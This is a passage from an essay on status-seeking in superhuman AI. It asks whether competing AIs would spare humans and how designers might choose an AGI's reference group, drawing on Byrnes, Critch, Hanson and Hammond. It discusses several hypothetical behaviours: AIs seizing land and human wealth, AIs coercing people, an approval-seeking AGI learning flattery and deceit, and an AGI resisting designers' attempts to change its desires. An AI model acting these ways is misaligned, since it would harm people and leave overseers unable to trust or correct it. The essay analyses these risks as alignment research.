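The singleton might be cautious about creating a peer. Suppose it would gain 20 units of satisfaction from outranking the peer and lose 1,000 if the peer overtook it. Creating the peer would be worthwhile only if the chance of being overtaken was below about 2%. With a peer of equal ability, the chance would presumably be much higher. A singleton that cared more about being first than having company would therefore keep any companions weaker than itself.

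A superhuman AI might also prevent anyone else from creating a peer, even without a status drive, because another superintelligence could interfere with almost anything it wanted. In the *Notes*, Byrnes discusses an AGI that wants a good future and decides to protect the world from dangerous AIs by itself. He is fairly confident that a capable one could permanently stop any rogue superintelligence from arising anywhere on Earth. It would have eliminated its potential rivals for safety, and it might regret their absence if its designers had also given it a human liking for company.

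## If it competed only with other AIs, would humans be spared?

A lone superhuman AI would have no other AIs to compete with, so suppose there are several. Each wants to outrank the others, and none compares itself with humans. People would be bystanders to a contest between much stronger parties. The AIs' wish for status would give them no reason either to hurt people or to avoid hurting them.

### What people would gain from being ignored

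An AI that did not compare itself with humans would not mind their successes, much as an Olympic sprinter does not mind a fast amateur. It could give humans a cure for cancer without feeling that they were catching up, and it would get no pleasure from keeping them poor.

An AI that competed only with other AIs might also have little use for what humans own. Superhuman AIs could soon be far richer than humans, and an AI that wanted to rise would target its rivals' wealth first. Taking wealth from a rival shifts the gap between them by twice the amount taken, because one gains what the other loses.

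Rivals can defend themselves, and most people could not. Suppose an AI gets one unit of satisfaction from each unit of wealth it owns, plus half a unit for each unit by which it leads its one rival. Taking a unit from the rival widens the lead by two, so it is worth 2 to the AI. Taking a unit from a human widens the lead by one, so it is worth 1.5. If theft from the rival succeeds only half the time and theft from the human always succeeds, the human is the better target. Without the rival, the human's unit would have been worth only 1, so competition between AIs can make human property more tempting even if no AI cares how much humans have.

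### Competing to be the most generous

Rivals can also compete by trying to outdo one another in generosity, which Hardy and Van Vugt (2006) call competitive altruism in *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas*. They argue that generosity raises the giver's status, which brings benefits that make up for the sacrifice. Chiefs in the north-west of America, for example, once competed at feasts called potlatches by giving food and luxuries to neighbouring villages.

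Hardy and Van Vugt tested the idea on 66 students in groups of three. Each student received 100 pence and decided how much to put into a group fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the three. A student who put in a penny got two-thirds of a penny back, so giving helped the group at the giver's expense. Half the groups then learned who had given what. People gave more when their contributions were public, and the most generous members gained the highest status and were the most popular partners for later cooperation. In a third experiment, giving earned more status the more it cost the giver.

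Raihani and Smith (2015), in *Competitive helping in online giving*, found similar behaviour outside the laboratory. They studied 2,561 web pages where runners in the 2014 London Marathon raised money for charity and donors could see how much earlier donors had given. After an unusually large gift, men typically gave £9.61 more than men had been giving before. They gave a further £28.35 if the large gift came from another man and the fundraiser was an attractive woman. Women did not compete in this way over attractive men. Raihani and Smith inferred the rivalry from the pattern of gifts and did not ask donors about their motives.

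The men were competing with other men, presumably with the fundraiser as their audience, but the money went to people the donors would mostly never meet. The contest made these bystanders better off. Humans could benefit in the same way if AIs admired one another for helping people.

It is uncertain how readily people compete to be generous. *Kill them with kindness*, a study of women's generosity, notes that much of the evidence comes from men and from conspicuous giving, and that the findings on women are mixed. In an experiment by Barclay and Willer, described in *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, two adults could each donate up to $10. The experimenters doubled the donations and split them between the pair, and a third person then joined one of the two for another game. Givers were more generous when the third person could choose between them than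 when their gifts were only visible. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* reports no such increase, and suggests this may be because being chosen in its experiment did not guarantee any money. If so, AIs might compete to be generous only when a good reputation brought them something they wanted, though an AI with copied human drives might want the admiration itself.

### Gifts for show

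A contest in generosity rewards the gifts that impress people, which may not be the ones that help most. Hardy and Van Vugt mention men in Micronesia who fish by torchlight, although other methods are more efficient, because it displays their skill and hard work. Suppose one AI eliminates malaria at low cost, and another spends enormous sums building a floating palace for every head of state. The second AI might gain more status if status rises with the cost of a gift.

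Help that nobody sees earns no status at all. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, modelled an individual whose partner in some cooperative arrangement is in danger. When nobody is watching, saving the partner pays only if

(1 − f) × Δw × (b − c)/(1 − w) > a

Here b − c is what the partnership yields in each round, and w is the chance that it lasts for another round, so (b − c)/(1 − w) is its expected value. The helper gives up a to raise the partner's chance of survival by Δw, and f is the chance of finding a replacement. Suppose the partnership is worth 4, and the helper gives up 1 to raise the partner's chance of survival by 0.4. Helping is worthwhile if the partner is irreplaceable, because it yields 1.6, but not if a replacement is available half the time, because it then yields only 0.8.

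An audience changes the result because onlookers may refuse to cooperate with someone who abandons a partner. Barclay concludes that when individuals can easily switch partners, they usually help more in public and less in private. A superhuman AI could probably replace any human partner, so it might help people generously in front of other AIs and neglect them in private. But its rivals would have a motive to expose the neglect and might be good at finding it.

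The audience could also reward the wrong thing. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and find it deeply satisfying to kill anteaters. They breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to the ant colonies to spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it, and the ants cannot understand what an anteater farm is. Conitzer is writing about how hard it is to instruct a superintelligence, but the problem would also arise in a contest, because AIs that ranked one another by the number of people they had rescued would have a reason to cause emergencies.

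### Whether AIs would admire kindness to humans

AIs that wanted humans' admiration would have to please or deceive people, but if they wanted only one another's admiration, kindness to humans would earn them status only if other AIs thought well of it.

Research on human groups gives some reason to doubt that humans would be spared. In *Nice Guys Finish Last* (Kellogg Insight), the psychologist Livingston says that generosity raises a person's prestige but lowers their dominance, because it makes them look less tough. He, Nir Halevy and others ran an experiment in which groups in a mock competition with another group were more likely to elect a dominant member to represent them than a prestigious one (Stanford GSB, 2011). People who shared with outsiders as well as their own group lost both prestige and dominance compared with those who shared only with their group, according to *Do “nice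 guys finish last”?*, a blog post that quotes a press release about the research.

If AIs compared themselves only with one another, humans would be outsiders. An AI that spent heavily on them might look weak or disloyal, especially if AIs competed in teams, such as clans of copies. That prediction extrapolates a long way from a laboratory study of small gifts between people. But gifts to outsiders can also display wealth, as the chiefs' gifts to other villages did, and a superhuman AI could make people very comfortable with a tiny fraction of its resources.

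### Retired among the robots

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about AIs' values and more about the law they share with them. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he recalls that when he asked his students what sort of future robots they would like, most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived ones that would stay below humans in status. Hanson compares this with choosing a country to retire to. Retirees want neighbors they like, low prices and little risk of robbery. Nobody would choose a country because its people were sickly, or because of their answers to a survey about values.

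He expects humans to resemble retirees once robots are vastly more capable, with few skills to sell and only what they own to live on. If the robots respect property, he thinks these savings could buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world. It is important that the robots use the same law to keep the peace with humans as they use among themselves, because they would then have their own reason to preserve it.

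Hanson's argument works only if AIs are rivals, or at least have reason to fear one another. A commenter on his post noted that the arrangement would fail under a single dominant AI but might work if many AIs competed. A reply to Hanson, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, objects that AIs that wanted people to flourish would in principle be far better for people than AIs that only traded with them. That is true, but it isn't an argument against law as protection from AIs that care only about one another.

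The essay *Might Law Save Us from Uncaring AI* explains how law might protect people too weak to protect themselves. It describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being robbed. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must persuade a majority to break the promise, and each person approached has a reason to report the plot, since keeping quiet may itself bring punishment. A successful robbery would also make the next one easier to organize, so the robbers would have to worry about becoming victims themselves.

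Suppose 100 AIs own 0.99 units of wealth each, and all humans together own 1. If the AIs seize the humans' wealth and share it equally, each gains 0.01. If an AI thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that it will be the next victim and lose everything, it does better to leave humans alone. Equal shares would also leave the AIs' ranking unchanged, so rivalry would give them no extra reason to seize the wealth. An AI that expected a larger share than the others would have more reason to join in.

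According to the essay, the law could fail if a single AI were more powerful than everyone else combined, since it would not need to persuade anybody, or if a few very powerful AIs conspired, which they could do more easily than millions could. The law would also be fragile if an obvious line separated the victims from everyone else. Robbers could then expect their own side to join them and would have less fear of being next, because no equally clear line would mark out another victim. The essay therefore recommends a wide variety of robots and mixtures of human and robot, and warns against separate laws for each.

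AIs that ranked themselves only against one another would already draw a line between themselves and humans. That distinction would keep them from envying humans, and they could also use it to exclude humans from the law's protection. Trade, friendship and common ownership between humans and AIs might blur the line, but a status contest that excluded humans would make it clearer.

### How much a contest uses up

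Even AIs that never set out to rob anyone might use up what people need. Economists often describe rivals spending to win a prize with a model called the lottery contest, which Gordon Tullock made famous in 1980. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, as if everyone were buying raffle tickets. If the prize is worth V, a rival that spends x while the others together spend Y can expect to gain

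V × x/(x + Y) − x

Spending more is worthwhile until the last unit adds only one unit to the expected winnings, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. If there are n identical rivals, Y equals (n − 1)x. Each then spends (n − 1)V/n², and together they spend

(n − 1)V/n

Two rivals spend half the value of the prize between them, and ten spend 90% of it.

Suppose the AIs compete for first place by building solar farms and computers. To use invented numbers, the world has 100 units of usable land, people need 40 of them for food and energy, and each AI would give up 70 units to be certain of coming first. With two AIs, the contest takes 35 units and leaves 65, more than people need. With seven, it takes 60 and leaves exactly 40. With ten, it takes 63 and leaves 37, three fewer than people need.

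The number of rivals matters less than how badly they want to win, because together they never use more land than V, the amount first place is worth to each of them. Going from two rivals to a thousand at most doubles the land they use. But if first place were worth 130 units of land to each AI, just two of them would use 65 units, enough to leave people short.

More efficient technology might not help. If every AI got twice as much computing from each unit of land, their shares of the total would not change, so in this model they would still use 63 units. The improvement would protect people only if it also reduced the land people need, for example by producing the same food from fewer fields.

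The example assumes that the AIs are equally strong, decide once, and cannot agree to hold back. It also assumes that land is the only resource they can use to compete, and that they don't compensate the people already using it. If one AI were far stronger than the rest, the others would have less reason to take land, and the total taken would fall. The AIs might also build in deserts or in space, where their farms would not displace crops. The model is a poor forecast, but it shows that a few AIs competing for a valuable enough prize could leave people without enough to live on, even if the AIs never thought about people.

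### Arms races

The economist Robert Frank has long argued that much competitive spending is wasted because only relative position decides the result. He calls such contests positional arms races. One of his examples is the bull elk, whose huge antlers help him win fights over females but make it harder to escape wolves among trees. If every bull's antlers were half the size, the same bulls would win the same fights and all of them would be safer, but a single bull with smaller antlers would lose.

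The ten AIs are in the same position. Each spends 6.3 units of land on a one-in-ten chance of a prize worth 70, so its expected gain is only 0.7 units. If they all agreed to halve their spending, their chances would not change, and each would expect to gain 3.85 units. The contest would take a total of 31.5 units of land, leaving people more than enough. But if the other nine kept to the agreement, an AI that secretly spent 16.2 units would win 36% of the time and expect to gain about 9.25 units.

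AIs would thus have a selfish reason to limit their contest, provided they could catch cheaters. For people, Frank proposes taxing heavy spending, so that everyone spends less and keeps the same rank. But the limits AIs agreed on would reflect the harm the contest did to them. They might ration computer chips, which they all needed, and do nothing to protect farmland, which only humans needed.

### Tools, trophies and territory

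Humans would sometimes be useful to competing AIs. They might still vote, own companies and bring lawsuits, so an AI could try to turn them against a competitor. Hammond, Chan and colleagues warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that advanced AI could make coercion easier and more common, with threats aimed at people or at AI systems that work for them. If one AI cared about humans and its rival did not, the rival might threaten people to extract concessions, and the threats would be more effective the more the first AI cared.

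Human rulers have also used people of low rank to display their power. In a 2016 study, Joseph Watts and colleagues examined ritual human sacrifice in 93 traditional Austronesian societies, a group of related cultures across the Pacific and South-East Asia. Five of the 20 egalitarian societies practised it, compared with 17 of the 46 moderately stratified ones and 18 of the 27 highly stratified ones. The victims were typically of low status, such as slaves, and chiefs and priests ordered the killings. Using the family tree of the societies' languages, the researchers inferred that sacrifice helped keep class systems in place once they had formed.

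The victims neither competed for the chiefs' rank nor threatened it. Their deaths seem to have mattered because of their effect on onlookers. But most of the onlookers were human and could imagine dying the same way, which is presumably why the display was so frightening. A human's death would not make rival AIs fear for themselves, so killing humans would be a poor way to intimidate them.

Trophies are a closer match, because a collector can prize something without comparing himself with it. Franck Courchamp and colleagues argued in 2006 that people's taste for rarity can drive a species to extinction. Hunting normally becomes unprofitable before a species dies out, because the last animals are too hard to find. But if buyers pay more as the species gets rarer, the price can rise faster than the cost of hunting, and hunting continues until none are left.

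Rhinoceros horn shows how quickly this kind of demand can grow. Poachers killed 13 rhinos in South Africa in 2007 and 1,215 in 2014, according to official counts. Much of the demand came from Vietnam, where some wealthy buyers gave horn to business partners or officials as prestigious gifts. Others used it as medicine, so status was only part of the reason. Neither group had anything against rhinos, and probably few had ever seen a wild one.

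AIs might compete for rare trophies, and humans could become rare. But a living trophy can be worth more than a dead one. Zoos compete for prestige by keeping giant pandas healthy and breeding them. An AI whose status depended on owning the last speakers of a language, or the best human violinists, would look after them but might not let them leave.

### Harm by accident

On a crowded beach, a male elephant seal weighing around two tonnes may charge at a rival and crush pups that weigh about 40 kilograms. The pups are not competing with him, and he gains nothing from their deaths. He loses little, since another male may have fathered them the year before. Pups also starve after losing their mothers and die from bites by other females.

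A male elephant seal probably doesn't understand what he is doing to the pups, but an AI would. It could take more care if it saw a reason to, and avoiding people might put it at only a small disadvantage. But in a close contest it might not accept even that. An AI that lost its lead by pausing to spare a village would lose status to a rival that didn't pause.

Accidents between rivals can also be much larger. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, imagines a "flash war" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Two countries each build an AI system to monitor the other's weapons, and each promises total retaliation if its system detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a variant, humans make the final decision but act on the faulty information. Better sensors would make such a war less likely, but Critch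 thinks the underlying danger is that each side deters the other with catastrophic threats.

### Harm that nobody intends

In Critch's main story, competition between companies threatens human survival without an accident or a war. Companies adopt software that manages staff, and those that automate faster outcompete the rest. In time, the automated companies trade mostly with each other and no longer need human workers or customers. At first people enjoy cheap goods and see no reason to object. By the time they realize that the companies' goals do not include human survival, nobody can stop the factories, because they are too well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

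Critch tells the story several times, changing which jobs machines take first and whether the banks keep up, and it ends the same way each time. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant, who still get there if a different person takes the lead or someone wanders off and comes back. He concludes that fixing one AI or shutting down one company might make no difference if competitive pressure brought another to take its place, so people would also have to reduce the pressure itself.

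One objection is that an automated company that faithfully served its shareholders could produce and trade just as efficiently as the others, and would have no reason to spend its profits on destroying the air those shareholders breathed. So competition alone does not explain the ending, which also requires AIs whose goals differ from their owners'. Critch's companies meet this condition, since he describes their true objectives as opaque products of training. A status drive copied from humans is one way such a difference could arise, because an AI that served its owners well in other respects might still spend their money on beating its rivals.

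AIs that faithfully serve different owners could also harm people. Hammond and colleagues stress that aligning each AI with its user does not prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. They describe GovSim, a 2024 experiment in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the most advanced of the 15 models, the resource survived only 54% of the time. They add that in earlier work on such dilemmas, agents often responded to a rival's overuse by taking more themselves, which sped up the collapse.

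Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about superhuman AIs, which might manage a shared lake very well. It is more worrying that GovSim's agents had a stake in the resource and destroyed it anyway. Unless their machines depended on farmland or oxygen, AIs competing for status would have no such stake in them, so even perfect cooperation among the AIs would not preserve them.

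### Whether balanced rivals would show restraint

More hopeful people reply that evenly matched rivals usually learn to avoid fighting. Each can hurt the other, so they do better to divide a territory or find a new one than to fight to the end. Companies rarely use violence against their competitors, and most animals threaten each other far more often than they fight to the death.

AIs might be better than people at settling conflicts. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AIs could search more possible compromises, monitor agreements and act as mediators. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's workings and make promises that others could check, which could solve the problem of cheating in an arms race. But Hammond and colleagues point out that solving humans' conflicts would not end conflict among AIs, just as adults can stop children from fighting and still fight among themselves.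 They also report an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which early language models ran eight imaginary countries. All five models showed some escalation, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options available.

Even if AIs restrained themselves, peace among them might still harm humans. In one version of Critch's story, three automated organizations avoid war by dividing the Earth and the space above it into sectors. Each then covers its own sector with factories, and people die out as they do in the other versions. European governments did something similar at the Berlin conference of 1884–85, where they agreed on rules for recognizing one another's claims in Africa without inviting any African ruler. The agreement reduced the risk of war between Europeans and made it easier for them to take over African land.

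Restraint between AIs would still help people by making a flash war less likely and perhaps by reducing the total resources the AIs used to compete. Whether it protected human property would depend on whether the agreement recognized humans as owners, as Hanson hopes, or treated their possessions as unclaimed.

### What would make the difference

Whether humans would be spared would depend first on what the AIs competed in. A contest to own the most land sounds more harmful than a contest to write the best poem, but more computing power would help in almost any contest of skill. Suppose two equally matched AIs play each other at chess, and each doubling of computing power raises an AI's rating by 50 points. Under the Elo formula, the first to double its power can expect to score 57% instead of 50%, until the other doubles its own and brings the score back to 50%. After ten such rounds, each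 uses 1,024 times as much computing power as it did at the start, and neither is ahead.

A fixed computing budget would prevent an arms race between two AIs, just as limits on engine size keep some motor races affordable. If both had to play on identical computers, neither would gain from acquiring more computing power, and the game could go on forever without using much electricity. But this would work only if they cared about winning under the rules. An AI that wanted to be the best without qualification, as Lee Sedol apparently did, might not be satisfied with winning on equal hardware.

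Whether humans were spared would depend partly on who judged the AIs' status, because rivals adapt to whatever earns admiration. If humans were the judges and could tell real help from pretense, AIs would compete to be useful to them. Superhuman AIs could probably manipulate human judges, so this would work best if some AIs had an interest in exposing the others' tricks. If AIs were the judges, people's safety would depend on what those AIs admired. An AI that admired mercy could give others a reason to be merciful, while a group that admired only size would encourage its members to grow even if that harmed everyone else.

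Ownership could change the result even if the AIs and their contest stayed the same. In the land example, the ten AIs took 63 units and left people three short. Suppose instead that people own all 100 units and the AIs have to rent what they use. People can keep the 40 they need and rent out the other 60, and the harder the AIs compete, the more rent people collect.

This protects only people who own land. If a few people owned all of it, they might rent 63 units to the AIs and leave everyone else to bid for the remaining 37. Hanson's retirees would face the same danger if they had saved money instead of buying property. Competition between AIs could raise food and electricity prices faster than their savings grew, so they could go hungry even if everyone obeyed the law.

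Ownership would also be the hardest of these conditions to maintain, because it depends on AIs continuing to obey people who could no longer force them to. If several AIs were evenly matched and relied on the same law to protect their own property, they would have a reason to keep paying humans rent. If one pulled far ahead, or they all agreed the law did not apply to humans, the rent would stop. The danger to humans would then depend on what the AIs were competing in.

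## Can designers choose the reference group, and would the choice hold?

The programmers who write an AI's reward function could try to choose in advance whom it competes with and whom it wants to impress. Parents try something similar when they choose a school, but they cannot edit a child's instincts. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes several ways programmers could shape an AI's social drives this way. His proposals are for a kind of AI that nobody has built, and he says he expects even his favourite plan to fail.

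### Leaving out enmity

The simplest change would be to fix the friend-or-enemy setting at a positive value, so that the AGI never enjoyed provoking anyone or seeing anyone suffer. Byrnes thinks it could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. If its empathy needed some spite to work, he would keep the amount very low or perhaps allow it only during training.

The AGI could still have rivals for other people's approval. But unless the designers also made it care about the size of its lead, it would have no reason to keep hurting a rival who had already lost.

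An AGI that could not see anybody as an enemy would probably care about more people's opinions of it, though Byrnes doesn't discuss this. On his theory, people don't want admiration from their enemies, so a politician can shrug off the contempt of a newspaper she despises. The AGI would lack this protection, so a blackmailer's scorn might bother it as much as a friend's.

### Tuning the detectors to people

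Programmers could also choose what triggers the AGI's conspecific signal. Byrnes's gut feeling is that its detectors should respond to people but not animals, although the detectors in humans seem to respond to charismatic animals too. He expects that people will want animals treated well and that the AGI will go along with them. He adds that people want this when it costs nothing, which is a large qualification, since kindness to farm animals usually costs money.

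If the detectors also ignored other AIs, the AGI would not care what those AIs thought of it, though it could still mind losing customers or computer chips to them. Only humans' opinions could hurt its pride. Humans would no longer be bystanders to a status contest among AIs, but they would have to live with an AI that cared a great deal about what they thought of it.

Tuning the detectors this way would also settle a moral question that may still be open, because the AGI would be indifferent to the suffering of any AIs that turned out to have feelings, including its own copies.

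### Choosing whose approval counts

Byrnes would have the AGI learn to want approval through live conversation. A person would give it a problem and say "great!" when it solved it. Designers could choose whose approval mattered by using a video classifier, software that recognizes what a video shows. Byrnes contrasts this with human parents, who can't stop their teenagers from coming to admire the worst people.

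If the designers chose a man called Hugh as the reference group, he would be the AGI's audience, and its rivals would be anyone else who wanted his good opinion. These might include other AIs, but also Hugh's human colleagues, whom the designers presumably wanted to protect.

How fiercely the AGIs competed would depend on how Hugh gave his approval. If ten AGIs each solved a problem and he praised only the best solution, one could win his praise only if the other nine did not. If he judged each solution against a fixed standard, all ten could please him. Developers often train present language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Training an AGI that craved approval this way might teach it that praise was scarce.

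Byrnes's main objection is that wanting a particular person's approval tends to produce flattery and deceit. Designers can choose Hugh as that person, but they cannot finely control which of his preferences the AGI learns to satisfy. Suppose Hugh has praised the AGI 90 times for honest work and 10 times for work that only looked good, and has frowned 15 times when it gave him honest bad news. Honesty earned praise 90 times out of 105, while pleasing Hugh earned it every time. A system that learns what leads to reward will tend to learn to please Hugh.

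Designers might hope that the AGI would win approval honestly at first, so that they could stop its desires from changing before it discovered flattery. Byrnes doubts that honesty would come first, because Hugh's reactions depend on how honest the AGI seems.

He thinks pride in being a helpful assistant would not solve the problem either. Most people do not find it helpful when someone keeps pressing a point after they have proposed to "agree to disagree", so an AGI that modelled itself on the usual idea of helpfulness would let people go on being wrong.

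Byrnes would still have the AGI want real people's approval. The AGI is supposed to share its insights with them, and he thinks wanting their approval also has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness. He hopes to balance this desire with another source of pride.

### Pride that starts from an activity

That other source is the AGI's own liking for something. Byrnes hopes that delight in understanding would grow into pride in being honest and clear with others, as a love of wine can grow into pride in being a connoisseur. Delight in understanding would not by itself make the AGI safe, since any agent with goals has reason to avoid confusion.

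He suggests two ways a private liking could become a social pride. One is through admiration, when the wine lover comes to admire other enthusiasts and wants to be someone they would approve of.

The other is a kind of cross-talk between a person's own excitement and his idea of the listener's excitement. In *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an older post that Byrnes now considers mostly out of date, he describes how his son begs to tell him about discoveries in a Zelda video game. Even if Byrnes tells him beforehand and afterwards that he isn't impressed, the boy is just as eager the next day. Byrnes used to attribute this to a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes. An intelligent AGI would soon correct such a belief, so pride that depended on it would not last. He now leans toward thinking no false belief is involved, which would make the pride more durable, but he is still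 quite uncertain.

Pride that came from admiration would still need a reference group, at least as an audience, but the AGI's enthusiasm would determine the group, rather than its designers. For a superhuman AGI that loved understanding things, the most exciting company might well be other AIs. Pride that came from cross-talk would suit humans better because it would depend less on who was listening, since even an unimpressed father will do as a listener.

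Neither kind of pride requires a rival, but a rival may still appear. Isaac Newton kept his calculus largely to himself for decades, so he is unlikely to have developed it mainly for applause. After Gottfried Leibniz published his own version, Newton eventually fought him bitterly over who had invented it first. An AGI proud of its insights might likewise resent the first AI to have one before it did, even if it shared them generously with humans.

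Byrnes calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would study how to protect the world from dangerous AIs, tell people what it thought, and leave the decision to them. He also doubts that such a convoluted mixture of drives could remain stable once the AGI had unprecedented power and could modify itself.

### The Bennington students

People do change their reference groups, and Theodore Newcomb studied a well-known case. In 1934 he joined the faculty of Bennington College, a new women's college in Vermont. According to Converse's biographical memoir, *Theodore Mead Newcomb*, the students came from wealthy and often deeply conservative families. They arrived during the Depression, when many people wanted radical reform. Newcomb followed them through their undergraduate years to find out whose attitudes changed and when.

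The students became more liberal the longer they stayed. Those who were most involved in college life and most respected by the other students changed the most. Newcomb thought many of them had replaced their families with the college community as a reference group.

The study does not rule out every other explanation. The Depression was changing political opinions across the country, and Newcomb himself helped organize student political groups on campus. The most respected students may have won that respect by adopting the college's views. Still, news of the Depression reached every student, so it does not easily explain why the more involved ones changed more. Later research suggests that students' peers influence them more than college itself does. Mendelberg, McCabe and Thal (2016) found evidence that campuses with many affluent students can make students more conservative on economic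 questions.

When Newcomb returned to the same women around 1960, their views had changed little, and those who had become liberal at college had kept their views as firmly as those who had arrived liberal. He thought this was partly because they had chosen husbands and friends who agreed with them. When he died in 1984, he and Duane Alwin were finishing another round of interviews, more than forty years after the first.

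The follow-up suggests that an AGI's early attachment to humans might last. But the students were also attached to their families early on, and a few years among new people still changed the views they had brought from home. Byrnes imagines AGIs that think 100 times as fast as people do. At that speed, four years of experience would take about two weeks, and weekly calls from its builders would come nearly two years apart in the AGI's own time. If it spent those two weeks among other AIs and was very successful there, it would resemble the students who changed most. Like them, it could then choose company that reinforced the change.

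Newcomb measured the students' political attitudes, so he showed whose norms they adopted but not whom they compared themselves with. They might have taken their politics from their professors while still measuring their success against their sisters.

### Thirteen-year-olds and 40-year-olds

Teenagers often change their reference group while still living with their parents. Byrnes observes in *Social drives 2* that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and dismiss 40-year-olds. An AGI that developed quickly might come to see humans as those 13-year-olds see 40-year-olds, as well-meaning people whose opinions no longer count.

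If an AGI's admiration worked like a teenager's, its builders might lose it long before the AGI overtook them. Parents generally know more than their 13-year-old children, have more money and make the rules, but the children still find them embarrassing. The children admire 17-year-olds because they are a little further along the same path. Similarly, an AGI might stop admiring its builders as soon as a slightly more advanced AI came along, and their knowledge and authority would not win its admiration back.

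Part of the change in teenagers comes from puberty, which designers don't need to copy. According to *Respect & Social Status*, from the UCLA Center for the Developing Adolescent, rising testosterone from about age 10 to 13 increases attention to social status in both boys and girls, and positive attention appears to be most rewarding in adolescence. An AGI's drives could stay at the same strength throughout its development.

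The AGI's case would be worse in another way, because it would never become a middle-aged human. Teenagers often come round to their parents' point of view when they have jobs and children of their own, but an AGI might never have that reason to reconsider.

Scientific American reports that methods of influencing younger children often stop working at around the age of 13, when children no longer want adults to patronize them. In a 2019 study, researchers gave students of this age a lesson on how food companies manipulate customers, rather than one on nutrition, and boys bought less junk food over the following months. An AGI that wanted respect might react just as badly to manipulation, and it could read in its own source code that its builders had chosen its idols. If they had not built it to take pleasure in provocation, it would not enjoy shocking them, but it might still stop listening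 to them.

### Whether to let its reactions change

Designers could try to prevent all this by freezing the AGI's reactions. Byrnes explains in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that a brain-like AGI would learn in two ways. Some learning would change its beliefs, as when a person hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, and some would change its desires, as when a person tries a new activity and enjoys it. The AGI would have to keep learning facts to be useful, but designers could switch off changes to its desires, either completely or in certain situations.

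The bridge designer had learned to find Maria's opinion moderately important, with an arousal of 0.5. Suppose she loses her power to reject its designs, and its arousal falls by 2% of its current value in each week that her opinion makes no difference. After a year, it would be about 0.17. An AGI that experienced time 100 times as fast could reach that level in under four days. This would happen because the AI had correctly learned that Maria no longer mattered to its success, without anyone tampering with its values.

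If the designers froze the AGI's reactions instead, her opinion would still matter to it, but its understanding of the world would keep changing. Suppose they froze its idea of a person while it responded to faces and voices. Some humans might later communicate through brain implants or exist as computer emulations, and AIs might have perfect human faces. The AGI would then seek admiration from those AIs instead of those humans. Byrnes adds that hard thinking about philosophy could cause the same problem without new technology, for example if the AGI concluded that a person is a pattern of information.

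He faces a similar choice about values in general. If designers lock in a value, they rule out moral progress, and if they don't, they cannot predict what the AGI will want. Locking in humans as the only audience would prevent the AGI from deciding that another kind of being's opinion also mattered.

On Byrnes's theory, human brains partly avoid the problem because the part that recognizes people learns only when a real person seems to be present. As an example, he imagines a supernatural being that offers him a bubble tea for his wife in exchange for vaporizing a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know and the aliens might look and sound nothing like humans, because the compassion he learned around people persists when they are absent.

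An AGI built this way would still see humans as people, even after years of exchanging text with other AIs. But it might not care much what they thought, just as 13-year-olds know that 40-year-olds are people but have little interest in their opinions. To keep humans as an audience, designers would also have to protect the AGI's sense that human opinions were important, which its experience would contradict.

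The AGI might protect its regard for humans itself. Byrnes has never smoked because he does not want to become addicted, and an AGI that valued its regard for humans could similarly avoid spending too long among AIs. It could also edit its own learning rates, which people can't do. He thinks there is a very strong default for agents with long-term goals to resist changes to their desires, but that it isn't inevitable, since people are often glad that they changed as they got older. An AGI that had already come to care only about other AIs would also tend to resist its designers' attempts to change it back, so they would need to get its reference group right before it became able to resist.

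### Leaving out status altogether

Much of this trouble would disappear if the AGI had no wish for status. It would have no audience to flatter or outgrow, and would compete with others only for things it wanted for other reasons. Designers could easily omit the drive to feel feared, but Approval Reward is much harder to give up because, according to Byrnes, it also makes people follow norms.

He argued in 2025, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, that Approval Reward keeps people from always acting as ruthless seekers of power. In a reply to a comment there, he describes a common type of sociopath as having very weak Approval Reward and sympathy. Such people care little about prestige, but some may still have a strong drive for dominance. If he is right, an AGI with the drive to feel feared but without Approval Reward would be especially dangerous.

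Indifference to admiration would not make an agent honest. In *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes cites the psychologist Martha Stout, who treated many victims of sociopaths and regards appeals for pity as the best warning sign of sociopathy. He suggests that most people dislike being pitied because it is incompatible with being admired, whereas sociopaths are free to seek pity whenever it helps them. His evidence is thin, just Stout's clinical experience and two people he has known. But if he is right, an AGI that didn't care about being admired could beg or play the victim as readily as it could boast.

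Some people hope to make AI safe without any social motives. A commenter on the *Notes* recommended a proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley to make AIs so averse to risk that they would take a small guaranteed payment over a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes objected that this would not make their advice honest. Suppose a company asks such an AI how to stop a competitor from releasing a rogue superintelligence. Honest advice might be unwelcome and people might ignore it, so the AI could earn its payment more surely by giving pleasing advice, even if that advice later led to disaster. A stronger preference for sure, immediate rewards would make the AI more inclined to please. The commenter disagreed, arguing that a risk-averse AI would work hard to make a catastrophe even somewhat less likely.

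An AGI that took pride in its honesty would have a reason to give unwelcome advice. On Byrnes's account, designers who wanted it to have that pride would have to accept some wish for approval. He once called the prospect of an AGI with the full range of human status-seeking "terrifying", but allowed that the wish to be liked might be worth keeping. More recently, he said in a comment that he does not mean to present Approval Reward as a plan that will definitely work. Nobody knows how strong the wish for approval would have to be to support honesty, or whether an AGI could have that much of it without also wanting to rank first.
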